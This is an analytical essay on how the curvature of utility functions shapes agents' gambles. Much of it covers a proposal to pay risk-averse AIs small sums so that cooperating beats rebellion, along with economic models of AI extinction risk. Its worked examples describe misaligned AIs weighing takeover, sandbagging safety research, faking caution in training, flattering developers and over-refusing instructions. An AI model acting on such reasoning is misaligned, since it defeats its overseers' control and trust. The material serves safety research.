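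## Gambles over resources and the price of cooperation

Armstrong's robot spent every turn on the more likely reward because each turn spent there was worth slightly more. An agent with linear utility in money likewise stakes everything on each favourable bet, and usually ends up ruined. The shape of an AI's utility function also determines how much a developer would have to pay it to cooperate when it could otherwise try to seize everything.

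### Staking everything

Suppose an agent can bet any share f of its wealth on heads, with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A win adds the stake to its wealth and a loss removes it. Each round multiplies expected wealth by 1 + 0.2f, which rises linearly with f, so a risk-neutral agent stakes everything in every round. After ten rounds, its expected wealth is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, times what it started with. But it has only a 0.6% chance of winning all ten bets and holding 1,024 times its original wealth, and if it loses any bet it ends with nothing.

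An agent with logarithmic utility chooses f to maximise 0.6 log(1 + f) + 0.4 log(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2. Gamblers call this the Kelly stake, after John Kelly, who showed in 1956 that it makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. For other values of the curvature γ, the best stake satisfies (1 + f)/(1 − f) = 1.5^(1/γ), regardless of the agent's wealth or the number of rounds left. The table gives wealth after ten rounds as a multiple of starting wealth.

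| γ | Stake per round | Average wealth | Median wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 6.2 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 67% | 3.5 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 2.1 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 20% | 1.5 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 10% | 1.2 | 1.16 |

At γ = 0.25 the agent has diminishing marginal utility, yet in the median case it loses about three quarters of its wealth. The risk-neutral agent also knows its odds, but it stakes everything because its wealth in the one case where it wins every bet is large enough to outweigh all the cases in which it ends with nothing.

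Every agent in the table stakes a fixed share of its wealth. An agent with constant absolute risk aversion stakes a fixed sum. Its utility is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is wealth and α sets how sharply the curve bends. With w in dollars and α = 0.01, it stakes about $20 a round, whether it has $1,000 or $1 million.

In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible number of tosses adds $1 to the expected payoff, which is therefore infinite, so a risk-neutral agent would give up any sum to play once. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed logarithmic utility as the answer. A logarithmic agent with no other wealth values the game at $4. But prizes that grow faster, such as e², e⁴ and e⁸ dollars, make its expected utility infinite too, and prizes that grow fast enough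 do the same for any utility function with no upper limit. The function 1 − e^(−αw) never exceeds 1, so no prizes can make its expected value infinite. With α = 0.01, the agent values the original game at about $7, however rich it is.

### A coin flip for 100 trillion dollars

Suppose an AI with $100 has one chance to seize resources. It has a 50% chance of ending up with 10¹⁴ dollars, roughly a year of world output, and otherwise keeps its $100. The first column of figures below shows the certain final wealth that the AI would value as much as this gamble. Each of the other columns changes one number.

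| Utility | Basic case | Prize 100 times larger | AI starts with $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5 × 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹³ |
| γ = 1 | 10⁸ | 10⁹ | 10⁹ |
| γ = 2 | 200 | 200 | 20,000 |
| α = 0.01 | about 169 | about 169 | about 10,069 |

Three of these four agents have diminishing returns, yet the payments they would require to leave the world alone range from $69 to almost $100 million. Knowing that an AI is risk-averse therefore tells us little about what it would do with such a chance. The logarithmic AI's price keeps rising with the prize because its utility has no upper limit. At γ = 2, utility is bounded, so a larger prize makes no difference, but the payment the AI requires on top of its own wealth rises from $100 to $10,000 as it gets richer. Under constant absolute risk aversion, the payment stays at $69 as the AI's wealth grows.

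Carl Shulman's 2010 paper *Omohundro's "Basic AI Drives" and Catastrophic Risks* was an early discussion of when an AI with a drive to acquire resources would do better by working with humans than by attacking them.

### The offer of $394

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*, by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, bases a safety proposal on the last row of the table. The proposal is meant for AIs that turn out misaligned, pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. Such an AI has little to lose by rebelling, since its developer would modify it or shut it down if it pursued its goals openly. Developers would give AIs something to lose by paying them for their work and letting them spend the money as they like, subject to some vetting. They would also train the AIs towards constant absolute risk aversion, so that small payments are enough to make cooperating more attractive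 than rebelling.

In the main example, α is 0.01. The AI gives a rebellion a 50% chance of success, and failure would leave it with nothing. It thinks that if it cooperates, there is a 51% chance that the developer will pay what it promised and a 49% chance of getting nothing. The utility of a vast fortune is practically 1, so rebelling is worth 0.5, while cooperating for x dollars is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)). The AI prefers to cooperate once the offer reaches about $394. A risk-neutral AI with the same beliefs would demand at least 98% of the universe.

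More generally, if the AI puts the chance of payment at p and the chance of a successful rebellion at q, the offer has to exceed

(1/α) × ln(p/(p − q))

| Chance of payment (p) | Chance that a rebellion succeeds (q) | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50% | $393 |
| 90% | 50% | $81 |
| 99% | 90% | $240 |
| 99% | 98% | $460 |
| 90% | 95% | no payment is enough |

These are one-off values. If the AI discounts future income at 10% a year, $394 is worth a wage of about 10 cents a day, or roughly 0.1% of what leading developers charged in 2026 for the same output. Many copies of a model may run at once, and nobody knows whether one copy would care about money that goes to another, so Forethought recommends paying each copy.

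Forethought also recommends paying tens or even thousands of times the minimum, partly to allow for error about the AI's risk aversion, its trust in the developer and its confidence in a rebellion. Paying more does allow for error about risk aversion, since ten times the money is enough for an AI with a tenth of the α. But it allows for very little error about the AI's trust or confidence. In the main example, cooperation can never be worth more than 0.51, so an AI that puts its chance of success at 52% will rebel whatever the offer, unless it comes to trust the developer more or its chance of success falls.

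The value of α can vary widely. At α = 0.000001, the AI is almost risk-neutral about everyday sums, so it is roughly indifferent between $1,000 for certain and an even chance of $2,001. It needs a payment of about $3.9 million to cooperate, or a wage of about $1,000 a day, which Forethought thinks a developer could afford for very capable AIs. Too high an α is also dangerous. If an AI can either steal $10 with a 99% chance of success or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394, it cooperates at α = 0.01 but steals once α is above about 0.07.

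### Why this curve

Forethought prefers this curve to constant relative risk aversion partly because it has an upper limit, but every constant relative risk aversion curve with γ above 1 has one too. A better reason is that attitudes to a given gamble don't change with wealth, so an AI that saves its pay doesn't become bolder. This also makes training simpler, because a developer can tell which choice is correct without knowing how much the AI thinks it owns or expects to receive. Linear utility is the only other curve for which attitudes to gambles don't depend on wealth.

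There is also a technical reason. With γ = 1 or more, utility falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. In the $394 example, both options carry some chance of leaving the agent with nothing, so both would have an expected utility of minus infinity and the agent would have no basis for choosing between them.

Forethought argues that an AI can rationally prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe, in reply to the worry that a clever AI might reason its way out of such a preference. The AI maximises expected utility and meets all four of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, so nobody can exploit it through a cycle of trades. It also resists the argument that a bet becomes acceptable when repeated many times, which might sway other cautious agents. In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson described a colleague who refused a coin flip to win $200 or lose $100 but said he would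 accept a hundred of them. An agent with α = 0.01 refuses both the single flip and the hundred, although the chance of losing money on the whole series is only about 0.04%. This makes the preference stable, though hardly wise. It is still unclear whether a trained network would have the preference consistently enough for the proof to apply.

### Getting useful work

A risk-averse AI might be a poor worker. Forethought answers that the AI needs to be risk-averse only about its own money. Hedge fund traders are risk-averse about their own wealth, but funds design bonuses that encourage traders to take risks with the fund's money. A developer could design an AI's pay in the same way.

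A richer AI might also lose interest in its wages. Forethought objects that utility differences describe preferences between gambles, not effort. That is correct if working uses up nothing else the AI values. If it does, the AI weighs that loss against the marginal utility of money, as the agent with a cost per proof did. Under α = 0.01, a dollar adds about 0.01 to utility when the AI has nothing and less than a millionth when it has $1,000. Forethought proposes training AIs to work equally hard at any level of wealth, and much of the usefulness argument depends on that training succeeding.

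Paying a misaligned AI could bring out abilities it would otherwise hide. AI researchers call deliberate underperformance "sandbagging", and a misaligned AI has a reason to do it on safety research that would make a rebellion harder. For a task that anyone can check and that lowers the chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%, a risk-neutral AI would require almost 2% of the universe, while an AI with α = 0.01 would require about $2.

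However, much safety research is hard to check, and an AI could hand in plausible work that helps a later takeover. Forethought suggests promising to pay the AI once people can judge the work. With a five-year wait and a 10% discount rate, the payment rises from $394 to about $633.

### Advice that nobody can check

In an online discussion of Forethought's paper, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that pay wouldn't help with the most important case of this kind. In his example, a risk-averse AI is advising its developer on how to safely build a much more powerful successor, which will destroy what the AI values if it goes wrong. The AI can give honest advice, give advice that the developer will like, or rebel. It gets paid if the developer accepts its plan, so the money rewards flattery and does nothing to make honesty better than rebellion. Honest advice is better than rebellion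 only if it has more than a 50% chance of preventing the disaster.

Thornley proposes a different contract in reply. The AI receives its wage as long as it does what the developer asks and isn't caught doing anything suspicious. It also earns a bonus if humans survive and later approve of its work. Flattery then earns the AI no extra pay, while honest advice gives it a chance of the bonus.

Honesty is better than rebellion for the AI only if it can also use its wage before any disaster, in a way that the disaster won't undo. Thornley calls this banking. In his example, honest advice leads to catastrophe with 99% probability and rebellion with 50%. The AI gives honest advice if it has at least a 49.5% chance of banking its pay, because the chance of a catastrophe in which it has achieved nothing is then below 50%. Thornley thinks almost all goals allow for banking, since an AI that wants paperclips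 created can simply create some. Banking would be much harder for an AI that wants to go on existing, or to decide what happens in a thousand years. The contract is therefore safer for some kinds of goal than for others, and the developer doesn't know which kind the AI has.

### Catastrophes and refusals

The curve 1 − e^(−αw) is bounded above but not below. Forethought illustrates this with an AI that likes blue paperclips and dislikes red ones. Its score p is the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones, and its utility is 1 − e^(−0.01p). From a score of zero, any number of blue paperclips adds at most 1 to utility, while 2,000 red ones subtract about 485 million. The AI would therefore give up an almost certain gain of blue paperclips, however large, to avoid a one in 100 million chance of 2,000 red ones.

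Such an AI can prefer to cooperate even when seizing power might prevent a disaster. Forethought works through a case with a 20% risk of catastrophe that a successful rebellion would remove. Rebelling has a 50% chance of success, so it halves the risk to 10%. Cooperating leaves the risk at 20%, but gives the AI a 51% chance of being able to spend $394 on softening the catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe that isn't softened is then 9.8%, slightly less than under rebellion, so the AI cooperates. The argument is sound, but the margin is narrow, and the AI has to be paid in exactly those worlds where things are going badly.

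The same aversion to catastrophe can make an AI refuse too many instructions. If the AI cares about human welfare, it may reject an instruction that would almost certainly do great good if it also slightly raises the chance of something terrible. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out worse fates. Paying the AI reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the AI has a 50% chance of receiving and spending its pay if a catastrophe occurs, it tolerates instructions that double the risk. A 90% chance lets it tolerate a tenfold increase, and a thousandfold increase requires 99.9%. Ordinary instructions could raise a tiny initial risk a thousandfold. Forethought therefore advises against combining this kind of risk aversion with a goal of maximising welfare, and prefers AIs that follow instructions within constraints.

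Human society creates uncertainty for an AI that wants paperclips, and taking over would reduce that uncertainty. Forethought calculates that this barely changes the pay needed for the AI to cooperate. If a successful rebellion would yield 1,000 paperclips, the AI must be able to make 392.95 paperclips from its pay without this uncertainty, and 393.18 with it, however large the uncertainty is. The calculation assumes the AI is more likely to be paid than to rebel successfully, so it doesn't cover an AI that is nearly certain to win.

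### Confident AIs and lost warnings

With α = 0.01, an AI that has $800 for certain has a utility of 0.9997, so it rebels only if it thinks its chance of success is above 99.97%. Forethought accepts that extremely powerful AIs may be that confident, or at least trust their own strength more than the developer's promise. It wants to use weaker AIs, which have reason to fear failure, to help align the stronger ones. The proposal therefore covers a limited period, and its value depends on how much good work developers can buy in that time.

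Critics worry that making AIs risk-averse would also remove useful warnings. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether AIs would then rebel only once nobody could do anything about it. In the longer discussion of the Forethought paper, one commenter argued that the world would take a failed takeover far more seriously than an AI that accepts money to show it is misaligned. Thornley replied that anyone with access to the AI could run their own test by giving it money, telling it to donate the money to a particular charity, and watching it disobey. He added that a risk-neutral AI would attempt a takeover only if it had a real chance of success, perhaps above 1%, and that this is too large a chance to accept for the sake of evidence. The commenter still thought failed takeovers would be better evidence, but on balance preferred AIs to be risk-averse.

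Alex Mallen, another AI safety researcher, thinks risk aversion could be a good backup plan if misalignment seems very likely, the AIs are less than about 80% likely to succeed in a takeover, and developers can't pause. He wouldn't make it the main target, because an AI that works for pay does good work only to the extent that people can measure its quality. Thornley agrees that developers should first try to give AIs good goals, and regards risk aversion as a failsafe.

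### Threats and rival offers

If a developer can steer an AI with a few hundred dollars, someone else might try to outbid it. A bounded utility curve makes this harder, because the AI will prefer a 51% chance of $394 from its developer to a 50% chance of the universe from a stranger. Credibility therefore matters more than the size of the offer, and developers can build it through a record of paying.

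Wei Dai, a commenter in the discussion of the Forethought paper, points out that threats may matter more than pay. For an AI with $1,000, gaining another $394 raises utility by about 0.00004, while losing everything lowers it by almost 1, so a credible threat to its savings would influence it far more than an offer of more money. Dai also argues that the developer itself endangers the AI's wealth, since human error or a change of policy could wipe it out at any time. Over the years, this risk could add up to more than the one-off risk of being caught escaping.

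Thornley replies that the AI is effectively short-sighted, because it wants about $400 more than it has and cares very little about anything beyond that. At $10 a day it will probably earn the next $400 before any disaster, while an escape attempt would put that money at risk immediately. This reply is most convincing if the AI spends its wages as they arrive, because then it has few savings for anyone to destroy.

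Thornley expects developers to have the advantage over outsiders who make threats, because developers can see what the AI does and outsiders mostly can't. Dai answers that an outsider who threatens something irreparable needs hardly any credibility. Thornley also suggests that developers make small threats of their own, such as to create a few red paperclips, though he is unsure whether they would find this ethically acceptable.

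An unnamed critic in the same discussion objects that doing nothing may not be safe. An AI newly capable of seizing power knows that rival AIs may reach the same point within days. If a rival would destroy what the AI values, a cautious AI may have more reason to act than a bold one. The $394 calculation assumes that an AI that cooperates and receives nothing is no worse off than one whose rebellion fails. If waiting would leave the AI worse off than a failed rebellion, the price of its cooperation rises and may have no limit.

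### Where the curvature comes from

An AI's attitude to money depends on its goal and on what money can buy. If u is its utility over paperclips and f(w) is the number of paperclips it can make with w dollars, then its utility over dollars is u(f(w)).

| Utility from n paperclips | Paperclips from w dollars | Attitude to gambles over dollars |
|---|---|---|
| n | w | risk-neutral |
| n | √w | risk-averse, γ = 0.5 |
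| log n | w | risk-averse, γ = 1 |
| √n | w² | risk-neutral |

The AI in the second row is like the earlier agent whose easy proofs ran out. Its caution is less dependable than caution that comes from the goal, since new technology or access to another planet could make the conversion linear and the AI risk-neutral. Its caution is also weak, since it would still want about a quarter of the prize to give up the earlier coin flip for 10¹⁴ dollars. In the last row, increasing returns to scale completely cancel the diminishing returns in the goal.

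Forethought hopes that training will change the AI's goal. It argues that, if the conversion is linear, training an AI with a linear goal to be cautious about dollars must alter its goal, its beliefs or its rationality, and that confused or irrational AIs would do badly in the rest of their training. Forethought wants to pay in real resources rather than points the developer controls, because an AI could be cautious about points while remaining risk-neutral about the universe. The argument is plausible, but it only works if the conversion is linear over the sums the AI encounters in training. If the first few dollars buy much more than later ones, the AI can pass its training with its goal unchanged.

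Conversion can also make resources more valuable as they accumulate. In Dai's example, a war decides whether the universe contains no red paperclips or is full of them. Resources are almost worthless until they bring victory within reach, and near that point each one is worth more than the last. An AI with a steeply curved goal would then gamble to reach that point. Thornley agrees if winning the war is all that matters, but expects an AI to become cautious again if it sees even a fairly small chance that resources could soften the outcome in another way.

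### Training an AI to be cautious

Some of Forethought's proposed methods are standard, such as describing risk aversion in the documents that set out a model's character, or rewarding cautious answers to hypothetical questions. Two others use real money. In resource lottery training, the AI chooses between options such as a certain $4 and a 50% chance of $10. The developer rewards the choice that the target curve favours, then carries out the chosen option and pays out any money due.

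With α = 0.01, the AI prefers the risky choice in this example, which it values at about $4.88. With the same curve, it prefers $40 for certain to an even chance of $100. The developer can learn little about the curve from small gambles, because it is almost straight over a few dollars. For α = 0.000001, the developer would need prizes close to a million dollars to distinguish the target from linear utility.

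The other method, payment-augmented reinforcement learning, adds a payment to each reward that the AI already receives in training. The developer chooses each payment so that it raises the AI's target utility in proportion to the reward. With α = 0.01, no discounting, and a scale on which each reward of 1 adds 0.1 to utility, the first reward pays about $10.50, the second about $11.80 and the ninth about $69. A tenth would require infinite pay, so the developer has to cap the rewards or use a smaller scale. Because utility rises in proportion to reward, any policy with a higher expected reward also has a higher expected utility.

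This guarantees that a perfectly cautious AI would do well in training. But an AI that cares only about the reward and ignores the money would behave the same way, so doing well doesn't show that an AI is cautious. If each task can only succeed or fail, with two possible payments, the method doesn't distinguish between risk attitudes. Forethought suggests letting the AI bet on its own success in such cases.

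Forethought is cautiously optimistic about training AIs to be risk-averse, mainly because risk aversion is easy to reward correctly and the training need not be precise. An AI that learns the wrong goal may still be willing to take the deal. AIs may also learn risk aversion quickly. Forethought cites an experiment in which one pass through 32 examples made GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, choose cautiously between gambles. An AI that already wants vast resources and understands its situation could fake caution, so the training would have to work before that point.

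### From $100 to the universe

Nobody can train an AI on real chances to take over the world, so caution learned on small bets has to carry over to enormous ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They trained the model on gambles with prizes of at most $100, then offered it hypothetical choices between a safe option labelled "Cooperate" and a risky one with a prize up to 98 orders of magnitude larger.

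| Training method | Chose "Cooperate" at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | about 2% |
| Imitating cautious answers | about 70% |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Shifting the model's internal activity while it answers | 39% |

The effect appeared in smaller and larger models and in two other model families. It is large for so little training but still far from enough, and Zhang and colleagues say it is not yet a reliable failsafe. A model that cooperates 70% of the time would cooperate ten times in a row only about 3% of the time if its choices were independent.

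The test also can't show that the model has acquired a particular utility curve, because a model that had only learned to pick the likelier payment would cooperate too. Forethought would accept that as partial protection, but such a model would also choose a 99% chance of stealing $10 over a 51% chance of earning $394 through work. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to score answers, and it ranked properly cautious reasoning above both risk-neutral and overcautious reasoning in 99.6% of pairs. This suggests that models can learn the distinction, although recognising a good answer is easier than producing one.

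*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* trained models of 9 to 31 billion parameters on descriptions of their character to make them more cautious. The caution carried over to situations unlike those in training, and the amount of training text mattered far more than anything else the study varied. The study leaves open whether the resulting preferences are coherent enough for anyone to buy the models' cooperation.

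A commenter on the Forethought paper would be surprised if anything like current techniques made superintelligent AIs risk-averse, but considers the idea better than average for preventing a takeover. That seems a fair reading of the evidence. The experiments show that risk aversion can spread well beyond its training range in small models that answer hypothetical questions, but they don't test a model that believes the choice is real.

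### How cautious are current models?

Developers may already be making models more cautious without intending to. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) studied 50 language models and found stable risk preferences that differed widely between models. Training for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty made models more risk-averse, and a 10% rise in a model's ethics score was associated with a 2% to 8% fall in its appetite for risk. Prompts did not remove the added caution, which also affected the models' economic forecasts.

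This seems to conflict with the finding of Mikaelson and colleagues that newer models are mostly closer to risk-neutral than older ones. Both can be true if training for harmlessness makes a model more cautious while training for reasoning pushes it towards calculating average payoffs. *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, by Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, gives some support to this idea. It compares 20 models with people and with an agent that maximises its expected payoff, and reports that reasoning models behave differently from conversational ones.

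A single value of α or γ may not describe a model well. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) cites earlier studies in which models, like people, appeared to misweight probabilities or to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. An AI that treats 51% and 50% as the same number won't take the $394, however sharply its utility curve bends. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Tang and colleagues asked models to decide as people with different attitudes to risk would. The models did reasonably well in simple settings and worse in complex ones, and a real opportunity to seize resources would be very complex.

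Measurements of this kind mostly concern imaginary money or money that belongs to someone else. Forethought's proposal needs an AI that is cautious about its own resources but takes sensible risks for its employer. These two attitudes may be hard to separate. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model to be cautious about money, it also became somewhat more cautious about computing time, lives saved and its users' money.

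## Which conclusions survive a change of assumptions

In the same model, a developer might buy an AI's cooperation for $394 or might have to offer it nearly the whole universe, depending on which of two utility curves the AI has. A conclusion that changes this much with the curve is only as reliable as the evidence for the curve, so it helps to know which conclusions are this sensitive.

### Crucial assumptions

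Every economic model contains assumptions that aren't quite true. Solow accepted this in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), but he thought that "crucial" assumptions, those "on which the conclusions do depend sensitively", had to be reasonably realistic.

He was criticising a growth model in which production needs machines and workers in a fixed ratio. If people save 15% of output and each unit of yearly output takes three units of capital, capital grows by 5% a year. If the workforce grows by only 2%, more and more machines stand idle. But if firms can easily replace workers with machines, they use more capital per worker until each unit of output takes 7.5 units of capital, at which point capital also grows by 2%. The crucial assumption was the fixed ratio, which means an elasticity of substitution of zero, the opposite extreme from linear utility.

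Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (2010), describe this kind of testing as the way economists generally refine their models. Modellers often replace one unrealistic assumption with another and derive the same result. This is useful because it is usually hard to tell in advance which simplifications do harm. The same philosophers argued in *Economics as robustness analysis* (2007) that if a result survives when a false assumption is replaced, critics can no longer reject the result because that assumption is false.

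The method works best if the models are wrong in different ways. As the biologist Richard Levins wrote, "truth is the intersection of independent lies". Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova object that models are rarely independent enough for this. In reply, Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni defend the method for assumptions that modellers make for mathematical convenience. Varying these assumptions can show that a result doesn't depend on them, but it can't test the assumptions that all the models share.

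### One change at a time

Six assumptions are worth varying in models of artificial agents: how easily one good can replace another, how sharply the utility function curves, how utility behaves when the amount of a good is near zero, the shape of the feasible set, the time horizon, and whether the agent knows the outcomes of its choices.

| Conclusion | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A linear agent buys only one good | Substitution: σ falls from infinity to 1 | Reverses |
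| A linear agent buys only one good | Feasible set: the first units of each good are almost free, and later ones cost more | Reverses |
| An agent with diminishing returns buys some of every good | Near zero: marginal utility stays finite | Weakens |
| A patient linear agent never spends its savings | Horizon: a deadline | Weakens, since it spends everything at the deadline |
| A patient linear agent never spends its savings | Curvature: γ rises above a threshold (0.4 in the example) | Reverses |
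| An agent takes any resources that cost it nothing | Curvature: linear becomes logarithmic | Holds |
| Goods that the objective omits fall to their minimum | Curvature: the included goods have diminishing returns | Holds |
| Agents with utility n and log n behave identically | Certainty: the agents face gambles | Reverses |
| A few hundred dollars buys an AI's cooperation | Curvature: constant absolute risk aversion becomes logarithmic | Reverses |

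The two conclusions that hold assume only that the agent prefers more resources to less, while the ones that curvature reverses depend on how much it values each additional unit. A modeller who is unsure of the curve can therefore be more confident that an agent will take free resources than that it will bet them all on a coin flip.

Changing one assumption at a time can also mislead, because two changes may matter only in combination. An agent with linear utility never stops making free proofs. It still doesn't stop if we only add a small cost per proof or only switch to logarithmic utility, but it does stop if we make both changes.

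### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in return for rapid growth. The utility function here belongs to people, not to a machine. In the simpler of his two models, using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance a year of killing everyone. (Jones made up the second figure for illustration.) Society chooses how many years to use the AI, and the survivors then keep the level of consumption they have reached. Utility u(c), where c is consumption relative to today's, has constant relative risk aversion γ, plus a constant that makes life better than death, which has a utility of zero. Jones sets the constant so that a year of life today is worth six years of consumption, based on American values of about $250,000 and $40,000. This makes utility 6 + log c at γ = 1 and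 7 − 1/c at γ = 2. The best stopping point follows in three steps:

1. The value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is v(c) = u(c)/(c × u′(c)).
2. One more year of AI puts 1% of this value at risk and raises consumption by 10%. Society should continue until v(c) reaches 10.
3. With logarithmic utility, v(c) = 6 + log c, which reaches 10 when consumption is 55 times today's. With γ = 2, v(c) = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 1.57 times today's.

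| γ | Years of use | Consumption, relative to today's | Risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

Jones doesn't tabulate linear utility, but his equations imply that society would never switch the AI off under it. Each further year would raise expected utility while the chance of survival fell towards zero, as with the gambler who stakes everything on every favourable bet. The same is true for any γ up to 0.9.

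If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, society should stop using the AI once v(c) reaches 5. Since v(c) is already 6, the best choice is never to use it, whether γ is 1, 2 or 3. Someone who tested these values of γ at a 2% risk would conclude that curvature hardly matters.

### What longer lives change

In Jones's second model, the risk comes all at once, when society adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the largest extinction risk worth accepting.

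| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, infinite consumption adds little because utility is already 6 today and cannot rise above 7. Ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to that ceiling anyway, and after discounting it delivers half of the possible gain. The other half is worth a 1 in 14 (7.1%) risk of extinction. When γ is 1 or below, utility has no ceiling, so society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing.

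The ceiling on utility from consumption doesn't limit the value of longer lives, which add years of life, the same thing extinction would take away. In this model, halving mortality raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years and lowers the effective discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, which makes a constant stream of utility a third more valuable. That gain alone would justify a 25% risk of extinction at any γ, so an assumption about medicine can matter more than whether γ is 2 or 3.

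Halving mortality also reverses the effect of patience. If society discounts the future less, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because more future utility is at stake. If AI also halves mortality, the same change in discounting raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. This calculation keeps the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. Jones also gives an example without this faster growth, in which the number of births a year is fixed and there is no discounting. Doubling lifespans would still justify a risk of up to 50%.

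The model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, which would lower all these limits. He also leaves out safety spending and the option to wait until the risk is lower.

### Later versions of the model

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, revised in 2026, compare 1.75% growth without an AI takeover to much faster growth with one. If the AI turns out misaligned, everyone dies immediately. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the acceptable risk is about 45% at γ = 1, 0.28% at γ = 1.5 and 0.001% at γ = 2. (Their text prints the middle figure as 0.0028%, but their table gives a probability of 0.0028.)

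At γ = 2, Jones's limit for fast growth was 4.9%, thousands of times higher than Growiec and Prettner's 0.001%. The curvature is the same, and most of the gap comes from where utility is zero. Growiec and Prettner put the zero at subsistence, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount, which taken literally would put subsistence at about a dollar a year. Utility at γ = 2 is then already within a 47,000th of its ceiling, so no amount of growth can add much. In Jones's calibration, utility at γ = 2 is zero at a seventh of today's consumption. If Growiec and Prettner's model used that zero point and nothing else changed, its limit would rise to about 8%.

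Their qualitative conclusion that a planner with bounded utility should be much more cautious survives this change, but the claim that almost no risk is tolerable does not. Their tables also show that the effect of patience depends on curvature. When the discount rate falls from 5% to 1%, the acceptable risk doubles at γ = 1, from 34% to 69%, but roughly halves at γ = 2.

Curvature matters far less for the question of how much of its income a society should spend on making AI safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) examines this question, assuming that AI will go ahead. In its main case, there is a 1% risk of extinction after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. With a life valued at $10 million and no weight on future generations, the best plan is to spend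 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years.

Jones uses γ = 2 throughout. Solving his equation for other values, with the value of life still at $10 million, gives about 21% for linear utility, 18% for γ = 1 and 14% for γ = 3. The result is stable because the benefit comes from an observed value of life, and the utility curve is used only to measure the loss from giving up about a fifth of today's consumption. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the curve is used to value consumption at 55 times today's level, which nobody has observed.

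Other assumptions matter more for spending. When Jones drew the size of the risk, the value of life and the effectiveness of spending at random 10 million times, the best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the draws because the risk was small or spending was ineffective.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only people who are already alive and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Even with diminishing returns to years of healthy life, he finds that high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. This agrees with Jones's result on mortality but is not independent support for it, since both models let a longer life for some people compensate for a risk to everyone. Bostrom says he leaves out the perspective of someone who simply wants to minimise existential risk.

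Two other extensions deal with delay. An August 2025 correction to an online extension of Jones's paper, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, found that a pause was best in some cases. The original code had settled on local optima. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) studies when a pause is most useful. In its main case, a one-month pause at the start of a period of rapid progress lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.117, which multiplies the chance of survival by about 1.12. The benefit shrinks for later pauses and becomes negative just before month 16, because by then a dangerous model is already in use and there is little left for new safety knowledge to prevent.

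### A paperclip maker that restrains itself

In Gans's model of the paperclip story, the AI wants resources only because it can turn them into paperclips, and it gets no direct utility from power. The AI starts with no power and must use up resources to gain it, but each increase lets it take whatever weaker agents hold.

Suppose people hold 100 units in total, spread evenly over a scale of strength from 0 to 1. An AI that reaches strength y can take the 100y units held by people weaker than it, but reaching that strength costs it 40y² units. Each increase in strength gains the AI more than it costs, so the AI goes to strength 1 and keeps 60 units after costs. If reaching strength y costs 100y² units instead, the AI stops at strength 0.5 and keeps 25. Linear and logarithmic utility give the same results here, so the cost of strength determines how far the AI goes.

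Gans then adds two assumptions about how an AI improves itself:

- It can do so only by switching on separate AIs with specialised goals.
- Gaining power requires an AI that specialises in gaining power.

The paperclip AI now has the same problem that humans had with it. A specialist in power would want only more power. It would soon be stronger than the paperclip AI and would take its resources, and the number of paperclips would fall to zero. The paperclip AI foresees this and never switches the specialist on. It may still use research AIs, since these can't take anything by force and have the same reason not to create a specialist in power. Without the specialist, the paperclip AI has to get its resources by trade, and Gans concludes that humans can't be worse off because of it. That conclusion is too strong, since an AI that buys up energy can raise the price for people who never traded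 with it.

When the outcome is certain, the AI's restraint doesn't depend on the curvature of its utility function, because any agent that likes paperclips prefers some to none. Curvature does matter under uncertainty, for example if the AI can either make 100 paperclips by trading or switch on a specialist that will either obey it and bring it enough to make a billion, or leave it with none.
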